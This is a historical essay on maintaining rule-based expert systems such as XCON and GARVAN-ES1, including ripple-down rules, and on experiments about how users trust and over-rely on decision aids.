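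## Maintenance records of systems in daily use

The weather systems ran for a few months at a time, so their developers could leave the rules alone during a test and rewrite them afterwards. Digital Equipment Corporation could not do this with XCON, because its factories used the program on real orders from January 1980 while the company kept bringing out new computers and parts. The histories of XCON and GARVAN-ES1, a program that commented on thyroid tests in Sydney, show how much work it took to keep hundreds or thousands of rules correct. Most of the records come from people who built or maintained the two systems. They knew the work well but had some reason to present it as a success.

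### XCON from 250 rules to 6,200

*The Formative Years* (McDermott) gives rule counts for the first two years. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit) describes what happened when Digital's own engineers took over, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the rule count for 1987.

| Date | Rules (approximate) | State of the system |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
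| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for Digital's formal test |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten in a newer rule language, OPS5 |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all of Digital's US assembly plants |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Digital's staff take over maintenance |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Configures all VAX-11 computers made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

The drop in 1980 shows that the number of rules is a poor measure of how much knowledge a system contains. McDermott and three colleagues spent about four person-months on the rewrite, and the new version did slightly more than the old one with two-thirds as many rules. About 100 of the old rules had tested whether a step was finished, which proved unnecessary, and another 50 had looked up details of components. The team eliminated some 150 more by removing duplicates, simplifying the method and replacing groups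 of special cases with a single general rule. A fifth of the knowledge base had therefore been unnecessary, after less than a year of adding rules one problem at a time. McDermott expected XCON to need another rewrite.

XCON grew by 350 rules in the second half of 1980. Only about 100 of these supplied knowledge that the system had lacked when it made mistakes. The rest added abilities that nobody had asked for at the start or that McDermott had put off.

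In July 1980 a manager at an assembly plant said that XCON would be more helpful if it stopped adding missing parts to incomplete orders. This shocked McDermott, because supplying missing parts was one of the main reasons for building the program. But when a plant received an incomplete order, it assembled what it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and the plant could not use XCON's diagrams for any of them. McDermott and two engineers at Digital added about 50 rules that made the program configure such orders a second time, leaving out the components that lacked something they needed. The old rules had met their specification, but the specification did not match how the plant worked.

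Maintaining XCON soon took more people than building it had. McDermott estimated that bringing the program into regular use took less than one person-year of effort. For its first year of maintenance, Digital planned a group of 12: a manager, three people to collect data on components, five to maintain and extend the rules, and three to make the program accessible to other departments. The group also extended XCON to a second computer, the VAX-11/750, so the comparison somewhat overstates the effort spent on maintenance alone.

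The new rule maintainers needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5, but according to Polit, the group took about a year, with much help from Carnegie-Mellon University, before it could manage the system itself. Most of its members were engineers with no background in expert systems. Learning what the existing rules depended on was probably harder than learning to write a rule. When Digital acquired a second expert system, XSEL, which helped sales staff choose components, the XCON maintainers had no time for it, so the company had to train more people. It eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

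### Who measured XCON's accuracy and savings

The best-documented accuracy figure comes from Digital's formal test in October and November 1979. Six experts checked XCON's configurations for the 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest, and found 12 mistakes. If each mistake was in a different order, XCON configured 38 of the 50 (76 per cent) correctly; McDermott had promised at least 75 per cent.

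A sample of 50 gives a wide 95 per cent interval, roughly 63 to 86 per cent. The experts worked through the orders in groups of ten, and McDermott and an engineer fixed the faults from each group before the next, so the later orders tested a better program. All but two of the mistakes concerned finer details than human configurers worked out. The experts concluded that XCON would probably do a better job than people, whose attention lapses. Their opinion was informed, but McDermott does not mention anyone configuring the same 50 orders by hand for comparison.

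Many people at Digital then expected XCON to get at least 90 per cent of orders right before long. From May to December 1980 the plants instead sent in problem reports on about 40 per cent of the orders. An engineer investigated each report, and the causes fell fairly evenly into five classes:

- The database described a component incorrectly.
- A rule was wrong.
- A rule was missing.
- Someone had entered the order incorrectly.
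- The configuration was right and the person reporting it was confused.

McDermott records that XCON's poor performance in these months disturbed many people, but only the first three classes, about three-fifths of the reports, count against the system. If nobody reported the same order twice, XCON's own faults affected about 24 per cent of orders, the same rate as the twelve mistakes in 50 orders in the test. The agreement is partly luck, because the classes were only roughly equal and the plants may have missed some faults. It still suggests that the program performed in the factories much as it had in the test, and that people who expected 90 per cent had read too much into a successful validation. XCON might even have improved a little, since the average order had become considerably more complex by June 1980.

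Popular accounts give much better figures for later years, usually 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and savings of $25 million a year. Polit called the system of the mid-1980s far superior to the one delivered in 1980, but gave no error rate or savings figure. Soloway and colleagues described its performance in 1987 as satisfactory. Members of Digital's own expert-systems team wrote the fullest retrospective, *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*. Any estimate of savings must ultimately have come from Digital too, since outsiders did not have its order records or wage bills.

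The estimate may still be right. A company that employed a dozen people for years to maintain a program presumably thought it was worth the money. But checking the figure would require knowing how many mistakes human configurers made on similar orders and the cost of correcting each one, then subtracting the cost of the maintenance group. The 1979 test provides none of these numbers.

### Why each change became harder

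In 1981 McDermott reported that adding major new functions to XCON had required virtually no change to its existing rules, but in 1987 Soloway and colleagues wrote that the system was becoming increasingly difficult to change. Half of its 6,200 rules changed each year, or about 12 every working day.

Other writers repeated the estimate. Wright (1993) gives Digital's figure as 40 to 50 per cent of product knowledge each year and credits it to a 1988 chapter by Judy Bachant. Bachant also co-wrote the 1987 paper, so the two reports are not independent. "Product knowledge" might also mean something different from rules. A count of changed rules is a poor measure of effort, because correcting a part number takes a minute, while changing how XCON fills a cabinet might take weeks.

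One source of difficulty was the order in which the rules ran. When several rules matched the partial configuration, XCON's engine had to choose one. If one rule matched all the facts that another did and more, the engine chose it, on the assumption that someone had written it for that special situation. McDermott relied heavily on this behavior, which let him add an exception without changing the general rule. But it also meant that the order of the rules depended on their conditions and was not written down anywhere.

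In an invented example, rule A puts a module in the first free slot, and rule B reserves panel space for any module that needs it. Rule A matches two facts, the module and the slot. Rule B matches these and the panel, so it runs first and the module gets its panel space. Digital then introduces equipment with a limit on electrical load, and a maintainer adds a load check to rule A. Rule A now matches a fact that rule B does not, so neither is a special case of the other. The engine must use another criterion, and if it picks rule A, the module goes into the slot with no panel space. A sensible change to rule A can therefore break the behaviour of rule B, which nobody edited. The two rules do not contradict each other, so a consistency checker like ONCOCIN's would probably find nothing wrong.

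XCON's rules also depended on work that other rules had already done. McDermott had divided the task into steps and grouped the rules by step, so a rule for a late step could assume the results of earlier ones. This kept the rules short. But a maintainer who moved part of one step into another could break rules that relied on the old arrangement, and could not have seen that dependence by reading those rules.

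Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, blamed this sort of obscurity for what they called XCON's maintenance "nightmare". They argued that developers of large systems seldom specify each rule's function, so a maintainer has to work it out from the conditions and actions. They were writing about XCON at second hand and were promoting their own rule language, but their explanation fits McDermott's account of the program's design.

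New products made maintenance harder. Digital's older PDP-11 computers had more than ten times as many supported components as the first VAX, and the constraints on combining them were less specific, which required more rules. McDermott thought it fortunate that the project had not begun with the PDP-11, because Digital would probably never have adopted XCON if it had. Each new component could also require exceptions to rules that had been correct for years.

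### What RIME changed

Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME ("R1's implicit made explicit"), and began writing XCON's successor in it. RIME required developers to state what part each rule played in solving the problem, such as proposing a possible action or carrying one out. Maintainers could then read the order of the steps in the program instead of inferring it from how many facts each rule matched.

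Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential to make maintenance easier while Digital was still writing the new version. They could judge whether the rules were better organised and whether a maintainer could more easily find where to make a change. They had no record yet of how easy the new system would be to maintain through a few years of new computers, and XCON's serious problems had taken years to appear. Bachant, one of the assessors, had also worked on the language they were assessing.

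A later comparison of the two versions would have had trouble showing how much of any improvement came from RIME and how much from rewriting the system. The 1980 rewrite had already made XCON a third smaller, largely because the team could see the whole task for the first time and tidy up. Some of any improvement under RIME would have come from the same kind of tidying. To isolate RIME's contribution, Digital could have given the same list of product changes to two similar teams, one working on a cleaned-up version in the old language and the other on XCON-in-RIME, and counted the hours and new mistakes. This would have required a second rewrite, which few companies would pay for.

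### How a thyroid rule grew under repair

GARVAN-ES1 was smaller than XCON and had a narrower job. The Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney measured thyroid hormones for general practitioners, and the program added a comment to each report to help the doctors interpret the results. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) notes that it was among the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use and was maintained from 1984 until at least 1989.

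*Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, by Gaines and Compton, reports that by then the system had about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and produced some 6,000 interpretations a year. It had also become difficult to maintain, although thyroid medicine changes much more slowly than a computer catalogue. If one rule settled each report, the average rule decided about nine reports a year, and the rarely used ones must have decided far fewer. A fault in one of those could last a long time before a patient's case exposed it.

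Gaines and Compton give four patients' results that show how repairs accumulate. The rules used three blood tests: T3, a thyroid hormone; the free thyroxine index (FTI), which estimates how much thyroxine, another thyroid hormone, is available to the body; and TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The program chose its comment by a code number.

The first patient, case 2, had low T3 and a low FTI, and the right comment was number 32. A simple rule that gives comment 32 when both are low is enough for this case.

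Case 25 had the same two results but a high TSH, and should get comment 11. In an ordinary rule-based system, the maintainer writes a new rule for comment 11 and adds "TSH is not high" to the rule for comment 32, so that the two do not both succeed. Case 41 also had a high TSH, but this patient was ill and should get comment 15, so the rule for comment 11 now needs "the patient is not ill". In case 79 the TSH result was missing, the record showed hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid) and the patient was ill. The right comment was 14, and that means changing the rule for comment 32 again:

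The system gives comment 32 if T3 and the FTI are low and TSH is not high, unless TSH is missing and the record shows hypothyroidism and the patient is ill.

The rule began with two conditions. After two repairs it has three conditions and an exclusion with three parts, and most of it concerns patients who should get a different comment. A maintainer who reads it a year later cannot easily tell which patient each part was written for, or whether any part can be safely removed.

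Compton and Jansen traced the trouble to the way experts explain themselves. They found that experts always justify a conclusion rather than report how they reached it, and that the justification varies with the context. Suppose a pathologist is asked why case 41 should get comment 15 when case 25 got a different one, and answers that the patient is ill. That correctly distinguishes the two patients, but the patient in case 2 was also ill and needed comment 32, so "if the patient is ill, give comment 15" would be a bad rule. MYCIN's developers had met a similar problem with their physicians, who could explain particular cases much better than they could state what they knew.

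### A repair that breaks another case

Compton and Jansen used a case library to protect against bad repairs. Whenever a case forced a change in the rules, they kept it as a "cornerstone case", and after every later change they rechecked the program's answers for all the cornerstone cases.

Case 41 illustrates what this catches. When it arrives, the rule assigns comment 11 to a low T3, a low FTI and a high TSH, but the pathologist wants comment 15. A maintainer in a hurry might simply change the rule's conclusion from 11 to 15.

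| Stored case | Right comment | Before the repair | After changing the conclusion | After adding a separate rule for ill patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 25 | 11 | 11 | 15 (wrong) | 11 |
| 41 | 15 | 11 (wrong) | 15 | 15 |

Rerunning the library shows that the quick repair now gives case 25 the wrong comment, an error the maintainer would miss by checking only case 41. The maintainer can then restore the old conclusion for patients who are not ill and add a rule for those who are, so that all three cases get the right comment.

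The library does not test the system on patients who resemble none of the stored ones. Case 41 differed from case 25 in several ways: the patient was ill, the record lacked case 25's "ovulatory" entry, and a separate field for borderline TSH had a high value. The pathologist chose illness as the distinguishing feature. If the borderline TSH was the difference that mattered, the next ill patient with a clearly high TSH will get comment 15 instead of the correct comment 11, and checks against the library will still find no errors.

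A collection of cornerstone cases is also an unrepresentative sample of patients, because it contains the ones the program once got wrong. Patients whom the original rules handled correctly never had to be added, although they may be the most common kind, so a careless change could damage their reports without failing any stored case. A laboratory can reduce this risk with little effort by adding a few hundred ordinary reports to the collection. Someone then has to confirm that the stored comments are right, because otherwise checking changes against them will preserve old mistakes.

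### Ripple-down rules

Compton and Jansen's other remedy, ripple-down rules, changed how the rules fit together. A maintainer never edits an old rule. Each correction is an exception attached to the rule that gave the wrong answer, and the program stores it with the case that prompted it. The repairs to the four thyroid cases then look like this, leaving out the branches for other patterns of results:

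- Give comment 00 (no thyroid disorder), unless a rule below applies.
  - If T3 is low and the FTI is low, give comment 32, unless a rule below applies.
    - If TSH is high, give comment 11, unless the rule below applies.
      - If the patient is ill, give comment 15.
    - If TSH is not high, but it is missing, the record shows hypothyroidism and the patient is ill, give comment 14.

The program works down the list and gives the comment of the last rule that succeeded. For case 41 it passes from 00 to 32 and then 11, where it stopped before the repair. When the pathologist rejects comment 11, the program displays case 41 next to case 25, the case stored with the rule that gave it, and shows how the two cases differ. The pathologist picks one or more differences, here the illness, as the conditions of the exception. Case 25 does not meet them, so it keeps comment 11.

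The new rule can affect only patients who would otherwise have received comment 11 by this route. It cannot alter the comment for a patient with high T3, because the program never reaches the exception for that patient. The pathologist's reason, "because the patient is ill", therefore only has to distinguish case 41 from the cases already stored under the rule, which is the comparison the pathologist was already making. In an ordinary system, that reason would have to be written so that it did not interfere with 650 other rules.

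If several stored cases have reached the same rule, the pathologist has to write the new exception so that it excludes all of them, or add another rule that restores the comment for any it applies to. If the new case is identical to a stored one but needs a different comment, no condition can separate them. The pathologist must then find more information about the patients or accept that the comment is uncertain.

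One drawback of the method is that, in its strict form, nobody deletes or edits a rule, so the knowledge base only grows. The same knowledge may also be needed in several places. If the laboratory decided that illness should change the comment for every patient with low T3, the pathologist would have to add that exception to each branch separately, and would probably do so only after a case had received the wrong comment from that branch. The order in which cases arrive also affects the result. In Richards's invented knowledge base about animals, seeing a toad before a leopard would have saved a rule.

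When Compton rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 with ripple-down rules, about 550 simple rules replaced the 650 complex ones, and the rate of development rose from about two rules a day to ten an hour. At that rate, the whole rebuilt knowledge base would take an expert about 55 hours. The comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the rebuilders already had the old system and years of patients' results to work from, and XCON also shrank when its developers rewrote it. A ripple-down rule is also smaller, often with only one or two conditions. Still, over an eight-hour day the new rate is about forty times the old one, which is too large a difference for these advantages to explain easily. Most of it probably comes from no longer having to work out what else a new rule might disturb.

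Gaines and Compton also had a program, Induct, create ripple-down rules automatically from stored cases. To decide whether a rule was worth keeping, it calculated how likely someone would be to do as well by choosing cases at random. If a share p of all cases has a certain diagnosis, and a rule selects s cases of which c have it, the probability is

r = Σ (from i = c to s) of [s! / (i! (s - i)!)] × pⁱ × (1 - p)ˢ⁻ⁱ

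Suppose one case in ten has the diagnosis and a rule selects five cases, four of them correctly. Then r is about 0.0005, so the rule is very unlikely to have done this well by chance. Gaines and Compton saw automatic induction as most useful late in a system's life, when a laboratory has many cases and knows which measurements matter. But unlike Induct, an expert can notice that two patients differ in a way the database has no field for, and add the field.

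### A pathologist maintains PEIRS

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. It generated comments for thyroid, blood gas and several other kinds of report. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of them.

According to *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, PEIRS went into use with about 200 rules and had more than 950 after nine months. A staff pathologist added all the rules as part of his ordinary duties, without any programming. If the 950 include the first 200, he averaged about four new rules per working day. At Digital, five full-time people maintained XCON's rules in the first year, after about three months' training each. XCON had the much harder task of constructing a whole configuration rather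 than choosing a comment, so ripple-down rules cannot explain all of the difference in staffing.

These figures show that one specialist could keep adding rules to a system of nearly a thousand, which the Garvan's maintainers had found hard with 650, but they do not measure how often the comments were right. A pathologist who adds four rules a day is also finding about four reports a day that need correcting, out of roughly 100 with comments. This would be a respectable error rate if he read every report carefully and wrote one rule for each mistake, but we cannot tell from the number of rules whether he did.

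PEIRS could reach only one conclusion per case, so a report with a thyroid problem and an unrelated abnormality needed a combined comment, and the pathologist had to repeat the same knowledge for each combination. A later version of the method, multiple classification ripple-down rules, follows every branch that applies and collects the conclusions. Richards's animal example starts with five rules that name only the animal. Adding the type of animal brings the total to ten rules, while the multiple classification version gives both the name and the type with eight.

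PEIRS went out of use because the hospital installed a new information system that could not send it cases and receive its comments.

### Wrong rules, a changed world and changed data

XCON's problem reports from 1980 give a rough breakdown of maintenance by cause. Wrong and missing rules accounted for about two-fifths of the reports, or about 16 per cent of orders. These were errors in what the experts had said or what McDermott had written, and they would have needed correcting even if Digital had never introduced another computer.

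Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, doubts that such errors eventually run out, even in a subject that stays the same. He cites Compton's report of a system, almost certainly GARVAN-ES1, that always needed one more essential change. This is plausible for a program with rules that rarely apply, because the cases that expose the remaining faults become rarer as the common ones are dealt with. Case libraries and ripple-down rules suit this kind of maintenance best. Because the subject doesn't change, the right answer to an old case remains right, so a failure in the library means that a repair has done damage.

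When the world changes, a stored answer may no longer be right. If Digital withdrew a disk controller, every stored order that used it would have an out-of-date configuration. After a maintainer correctly updated the rules, tests against the library of stored orders would report failures, and someone would have to decide for each one whether the new answer or the stored one was wrong. A maintainer who trusted the library too much might undo the update. Whatever a team uses to maintain its knowledge base needs maintenance too, which Menzies calls the recursive maintenance problem. Moving rules to a new place raises the same difficulty, as it would have if the Air Force had tested Zeus in South Carolina against forecasts that were correct for North Carolina.

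Changed or faulty data can make an expert system's advice wrong even when the rules and the world stay the same. For example, a correct rule for fitting modules into a computer cabinet can produce an unbuildable configuration if the database has the wrong size for a module. Incorrect component descriptions and incorrectly entered orders caused another two-fifths of XCON's problem reports, about as many as the rules did. Digital had no single source for the descriptions, and much of the information was not machine-readable. Collecting eight to ten facts about each of 420 components had taken three person-months.

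The Garvan's thyroid rules included a check for one error of this kind. The free thyroxine index is the total thyroxine divided by another measurement, T4U, so the program could recalculate the index and report a discrepancy if the figure it had received was more than 5 per cent out. This check would not have detected a change in how the measurements should be interpreted. In 1989 the rules treated a T4U between 0.6 and 1.25 as normal. If the laboratory had switched to a test kit with a different normal range, every rule that mentioned a high or low T4U would have started to misclassify some patients, although a pathologist reading those rules would have found them medically correct.

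Rule-based alerts in hospital record systems have failed in this way. In 2016 Adam Wright and colleagues described four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to test thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It stopped working when the drug's internal identifier changed in another system. An upgrade to the record software produced numerous false alerts. A fault in an outside drug classification led another alert to suggest drugs such as aspirin for patients already taking one. Only the fourth malfunction came from a change to the rule itself, when someone accidentally edited an alert about lead screening for children.

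Wright and his colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, and 93 per cent of those who replied had experienced at least one such malfunction. Officers who remembered one may have been more likely to reply, and the figure does not measure what share of alerts were faulty at any time. Still, it suggests that a rule cannot be left alone once it has passed its tests.

A case library would probably have missed the amiodarone fault. The stored patients would still have had the old identifier, so the alert would have appeared for each of them as it should. Clinicians were unlikely to report the fault either, since they override many alerts and see the same thing whether an alert has failed or was not needed. Weekly counts of each alert would have been more likely to reveal the problem, if someone had compared them with the number of patients taking the drug.

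## Surveys and experiments on users' trust

Users who ignore an expert system's advice don't benefit from it, even when its rules are correct. MYCIN's developers expected explanations to do much to persuade users to follow the advice. Scott and colleagues assumed that both experts and non-experts would accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions. In 1980, researchers at Stanford asked physicians for their opinions. Psychologists and information-systems researchers later studied trust in laboratory experiments, where they could also deliberately give wrong advice.

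### What physicians said they wanted

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports on questionnaires from 146 physicians. Eighty-five had registered for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing and received the form about a month beforehand. The other 61 were Stanford faculty members or affiliated community physicians who had not registered. They were 41 per cent of the 149 the researchers had written to in that group. Nearly half of the 146 had no experience with computers.

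The physicians rated 15 statements about what a consultation system should be able to do, from -2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The table shows ten of them.

| Demand | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 |
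| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | -0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | -0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | -0.80 |

The survey cannot show whether physicians cared more about explanations than about accuracy, because it did not measure how accurate they needed a system to be. Its two statements about accuracy covered only whether the system should be perfect. A physician who would never use a program that was wrong a third of the time could still disagree that it must never be wrong.

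The ranking was fairly stable. Physicians in different specialties and kinds of practice made similar demands, although surgeons accepted fewer of eight proposed uses of computers (4.35 on average, compared with 6.03 for physicians in medical fields). Half of those at the tutorial filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their demands had risen, but the order of importance had not changed.

Teach and Shortliffe were inconsistent about how far their results applied. They warned that they could not generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, but wrote in their recommendations that there was no reason to expect a national survey to differ much. The warning seems better justified, because almost everyone in the sample was an academic or had ties to a medical school, and the private practitioners in it were less optimistic than the academics about how such systems would affect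 medicine.

### Why stated demands do not predict use

The physicians could rate both explanations and speed as important because the questionnaire did not require them to choose between a program that explained its reasoning and one that finished in two minutes. A physician at work has to make that choice whenever a consultation takes longer than the decision seems to justify.

Most of the physicians were also imagining a system they had never used. They gave ease of use a low rating, and they thought less efficient use of their time was the least likely of 17 possible effects on medicine. They might have answered differently after sitting through a consultation like MYCIN's about the man with meningitis, which did not get to burns until question 39.

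Teach and Shortliffe's first recommendation was to change existing clinical practice as little as possible and avoid adding to the physician's workload. Their second included explanation, so their recommendations did not simply follow their own ranking either.

General attitudes do seem to affect use. *Why doctors don't use computers* found that physicians' attitudes significantly affected how much they used an existing hospital information system. *Consultant Attitudes on the Impact of Computers*, a postal survey with 471 replies from 846 senior doctors, found that non-users had more negative attitudes than users. The direction of cause in the survey is unclear, because doctors who like computers may take them up, and doctors who have to use them may stop worrying. Even if attitudes come first and predict which doctors will try a system, adding the top-rated feature to an unpopular system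 may not get people to use it.

### What appropriate reliance is worth

Use alone isn't the goal, because a user can rely on a system too much. Suppose a system is right in 80 per cent of cases and its user in 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, on average:

- both are right in 56;
- only the system is right in 24;
- only the user is right in 14;
- both are wrong in 6.

A user who always follows the system gets 80 cases right, while one who could always choose correctly between the system's answer and their own would get 56 + 24 + 14 = 94. The improvement can come only from the 14 cases in which the user is right and the system is wrong, and a user trying to find them may wrongly override the system in some of the 24 cases in which only the system is right.

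The user therefore has to be quite good at telling the two apart. In the 38 cases where exactly one of them is right, tossing a coin gives 19 correct answers, for a total of 75, which is worse than the 80 from following the system every time. To beat 80, the user must choose correctly in more than 24 of the 38 cases, or 63 per cent. Choosing correctly in 80 per cent of them brings the total to about 86.

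Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, a reissue of a paper from the late 1980s, added a cost that this example leaves out. Considering advice takes time, so a user who rejects it has less time left to solve the problem. In their main example the aid is right 70 per cent of the time and the user, working alone, 60 per cent. After studying and rejecting the advice, the user is right only 40 per cent of the time. If the user accepts half the advice without being able to tell good from bad, the result is

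0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55

which is worse than either of them alone. The first three rows of the table use the 40 per cent figure. The last assumes that users decide whether they need help before looking at the advice, and that this decision takes no time.

| What the user does | Aid alone | User alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts half the advice, at random | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
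| Accepts 90% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Predicts own success correctly 70% of the time, and follows the aid only when expecting to fail | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The user in the second row can judge the advice to some extent and does better with the aid than without it, but would do better still by accepting all the advice. The mediocre aid in the third row gives a better result than the good aid in the second because its user is much better at spotting mistakes. Helping users recognise bad advice might therefore improve results more than spending the same time adding rules.

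These calculations also assume that the user and the aid make independent errors, which is doubtful for an expert system built from interviews with people who think like its users. At the extreme, the aid is right whenever the user would have been, so the user can never correct the aid's errors. Lehner and colleagues thought the loss from such overlap was small, but they compared two results that assumed different accuracy after rejection. If that accuracy stays at 60 per cent on average in both, the overall accuracy of the user in the second row falls from 74 per cent with independent errors to 67 per cent with overlapping ones. A system that reasons differently from its users may therefore be more useful to them than an equally accurate one that reasons as they do, although the physicians in 1980 liked the idea of a program that simulated their thinking.

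There is some evidence that users can learn to tell good advice from bad. *Cognitive Factors in User/Expert-System Interaction* (Lehner and Zirk, 1987) examined what happened when users understood how an expert system reached its conclusions. Lehner later reported that even a rudimentary understanding could improve performance dramatically, but he gave no figure, so it is hard to say how far up the table it would move someone. The result fits the arithmetic, since a user who knows that a program cannot consider some kind of evidence knows when to doubt it.

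### Agreeing with wrong advice

Many people do not examine an expert system's advice closely enough to use what they know. Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, gave 71 people cases in which the expert system was wrong. Of these, 36 agreed with it every time. The other 35 disagreed at least once but may still have agreed with it often.

Dijkstra explained this with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from social psychology. According to the theory, people who are willing and able to think about a message judge its arguments, while others go by cues such as who it comes from. The 36 who always agreed reported less mental effort, remembered less and thought the cases were easier. He concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and just trusted it.

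That is probably right, but the subjects' own answers determined which of the two groups they were in. Subjects who were less interested in the task might have made less effort, remembered less and agreed more, whatever they believed about computers. Showing that trust caused the agreement would require changing people's trust and seeing whether their agreement changed.

Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, found that 84 subjects rated expert systems as more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. The subjects also thought a problem was easier when the advice was said to come from an expert system and appeared as if-then rules. Developers had chosen this format partly so that users could inspect the reasoning, but it may have made inspection seem less necessary.

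In *True and False Dependence on Technology*, Will (1991) studied engineers using an expert system to interpret oil well tests, and reported that both novices and experienced engineers could accept a wrong conclusion from it. This finding matters because advisory systems are usually defended on the grounds that a qualified person always has the last word.

People can also prefer a computer's advice for its content. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) found that lay people favoured legal advice written by a language model over a lawyer's, even though they could tell the two apart at better than chance. The texts differed in this study, whereas in the 1998 experiment the arguments were the same and only the stated source differed. The preference might therefore come from the model's wording rather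 than from faith in computers. Lay people seldom know enough law to tell whether the advice they prefer is correct.

Some researchers have treated low reliance as the problem to solve. Parkes (2012), in *Persuasive Decision Support*, argued that a decision aid's persuasiveness is critically important because people can usually choose whether to rely on it. This makes sense when users neglect an aid that is clearly better than they are. But half of Dijkstra's subjects had already accepted everything. A more persuasive system would not have helped them, though it might have won over the other half.

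### How trust falls and recovers

The experiments on wrong advice each covered one short session, whereas the psychologist Bonnie Muir wanted to explain how trust develops as people work with a machine. She adapted theories of trust between people in 1987 and expanded her account in 1994. In her account, a person may trust a machine because it behaves consistently (predictability), because it has coped well in situations where it might have failed (dependability), or because the person believes it will cope with situations neither has met yet (faith). Users also have expectations about the machine's technical competence. Muir's practical aim was to calibrate trust, so that people would trust a machine about as much as it deserved.

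Muir and Neville Moray (1996) tested the theory in *Trust in Automation, Part II*, using a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Participants could leave a pump under automatic control or run it by hand, and they repeatedly rated their trust in the automation. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component.

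People used automation when they trusted it, took over when they didn't, and monitored it less closely the more they trusted it. Less monitoring saves effort when the trust is deserved, but it gives people who trust a machine too much fewer chances to discover that their trust is misplaced. Faith mattered early on, before people had much experience with the automation. A physician using an expert system for the first time likewise has only the developers' reputation and a few printed rules as evidence.

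John Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*, introduced faults into a similar plant and followed trust from trial to trial. Trust fell when a fault occurred, then recovered gradually. It depended on the plant's recent performance, recent faults, and how much the person had trusted the machine before. Two people who had just watched the same good trial could rate their trust in the plant differently if one of them had seen a failure shortly before.

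In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994), Lee and Moray compared people's trust in the automation with their confidence in their own manual control. In general, people used the automation when their trust was greater than their self-confidence and took over when it was lower, so trust ratings alone did not predict who would take over. For example, if two operators both rate their trust at six out of ten, the one who rates his own skill at four would probably leave the automation running, while the one who rates hers at eight would probably take over.

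It is sensible for users to compare the machine's ability with their own, and the fourth user in Lehner's table followed a version of this policy. It fails when users misjudge either ability. An overconfident operator will take over from a machine that would have done better, and learning more about the machine will not necessarily correct that.

Unlike an adviser such as MYCIN, a simulated pump acts by itself, and an operator can see within moments that the flow is wrong. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) distinguished automatic controllers, which a person supervises, from decision aids, which answer questions and give advice. He noted that early expert systems advised on problems without much time pressure, but that people were planning to use them in nuclear power plants, where time pressure is combined with danger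 and large sums of money. The pasteurisation experiments resemble those plants more closely than they resemble a hospital ward.

Visible faults lowered trust in these experiments. A physician who accepts a poor recommendation may not notice the fault, because the patient may recover anyway or never return. Trust in a medical expert system could therefore stay too high for a long time. It could also stay too low if the first advice a user sees is obviously silly.

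### Why a list of rules did not justify the advice

MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands let users judge the program by more than its past performance, but the rules they printed often lacked reasons. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey argued that a rule leaves out three kinds of knowledge. Structural knowledge relates the terms to one another, such as which diseases are kinds of meningitis. Strategic knowledge explains why the program considers things in a certain order. Support knowledge gives the reason a rule is true, such as the effect of tetracycline on growing teeth. One of MYCIN's meningitis rules applied only to alcoholic patients over 17. The age condition kept the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but the rule didn't show this, so a reader could easily mistake the condition for a fact about the disease.

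The developers had known all of this but had not written it down. Clancey later recalled labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and thought a better label would have been that they represented what three of the project's doctors knew.

Long chains of uncertain rules made the trace even less useful. Gaines pointed out in *Designing Expert Systems for Usability* that when many partial inferences contribute to a conclusion, an adequate explanation has to rank them by importance. When MYCIN answered a HOW question with seven rules for one condition, a maintainer looking for a faulty rule might have wanted all seven, but a physician deciding whether to give a drug would usually want the two or three strongest reasons and anything that counted against it.

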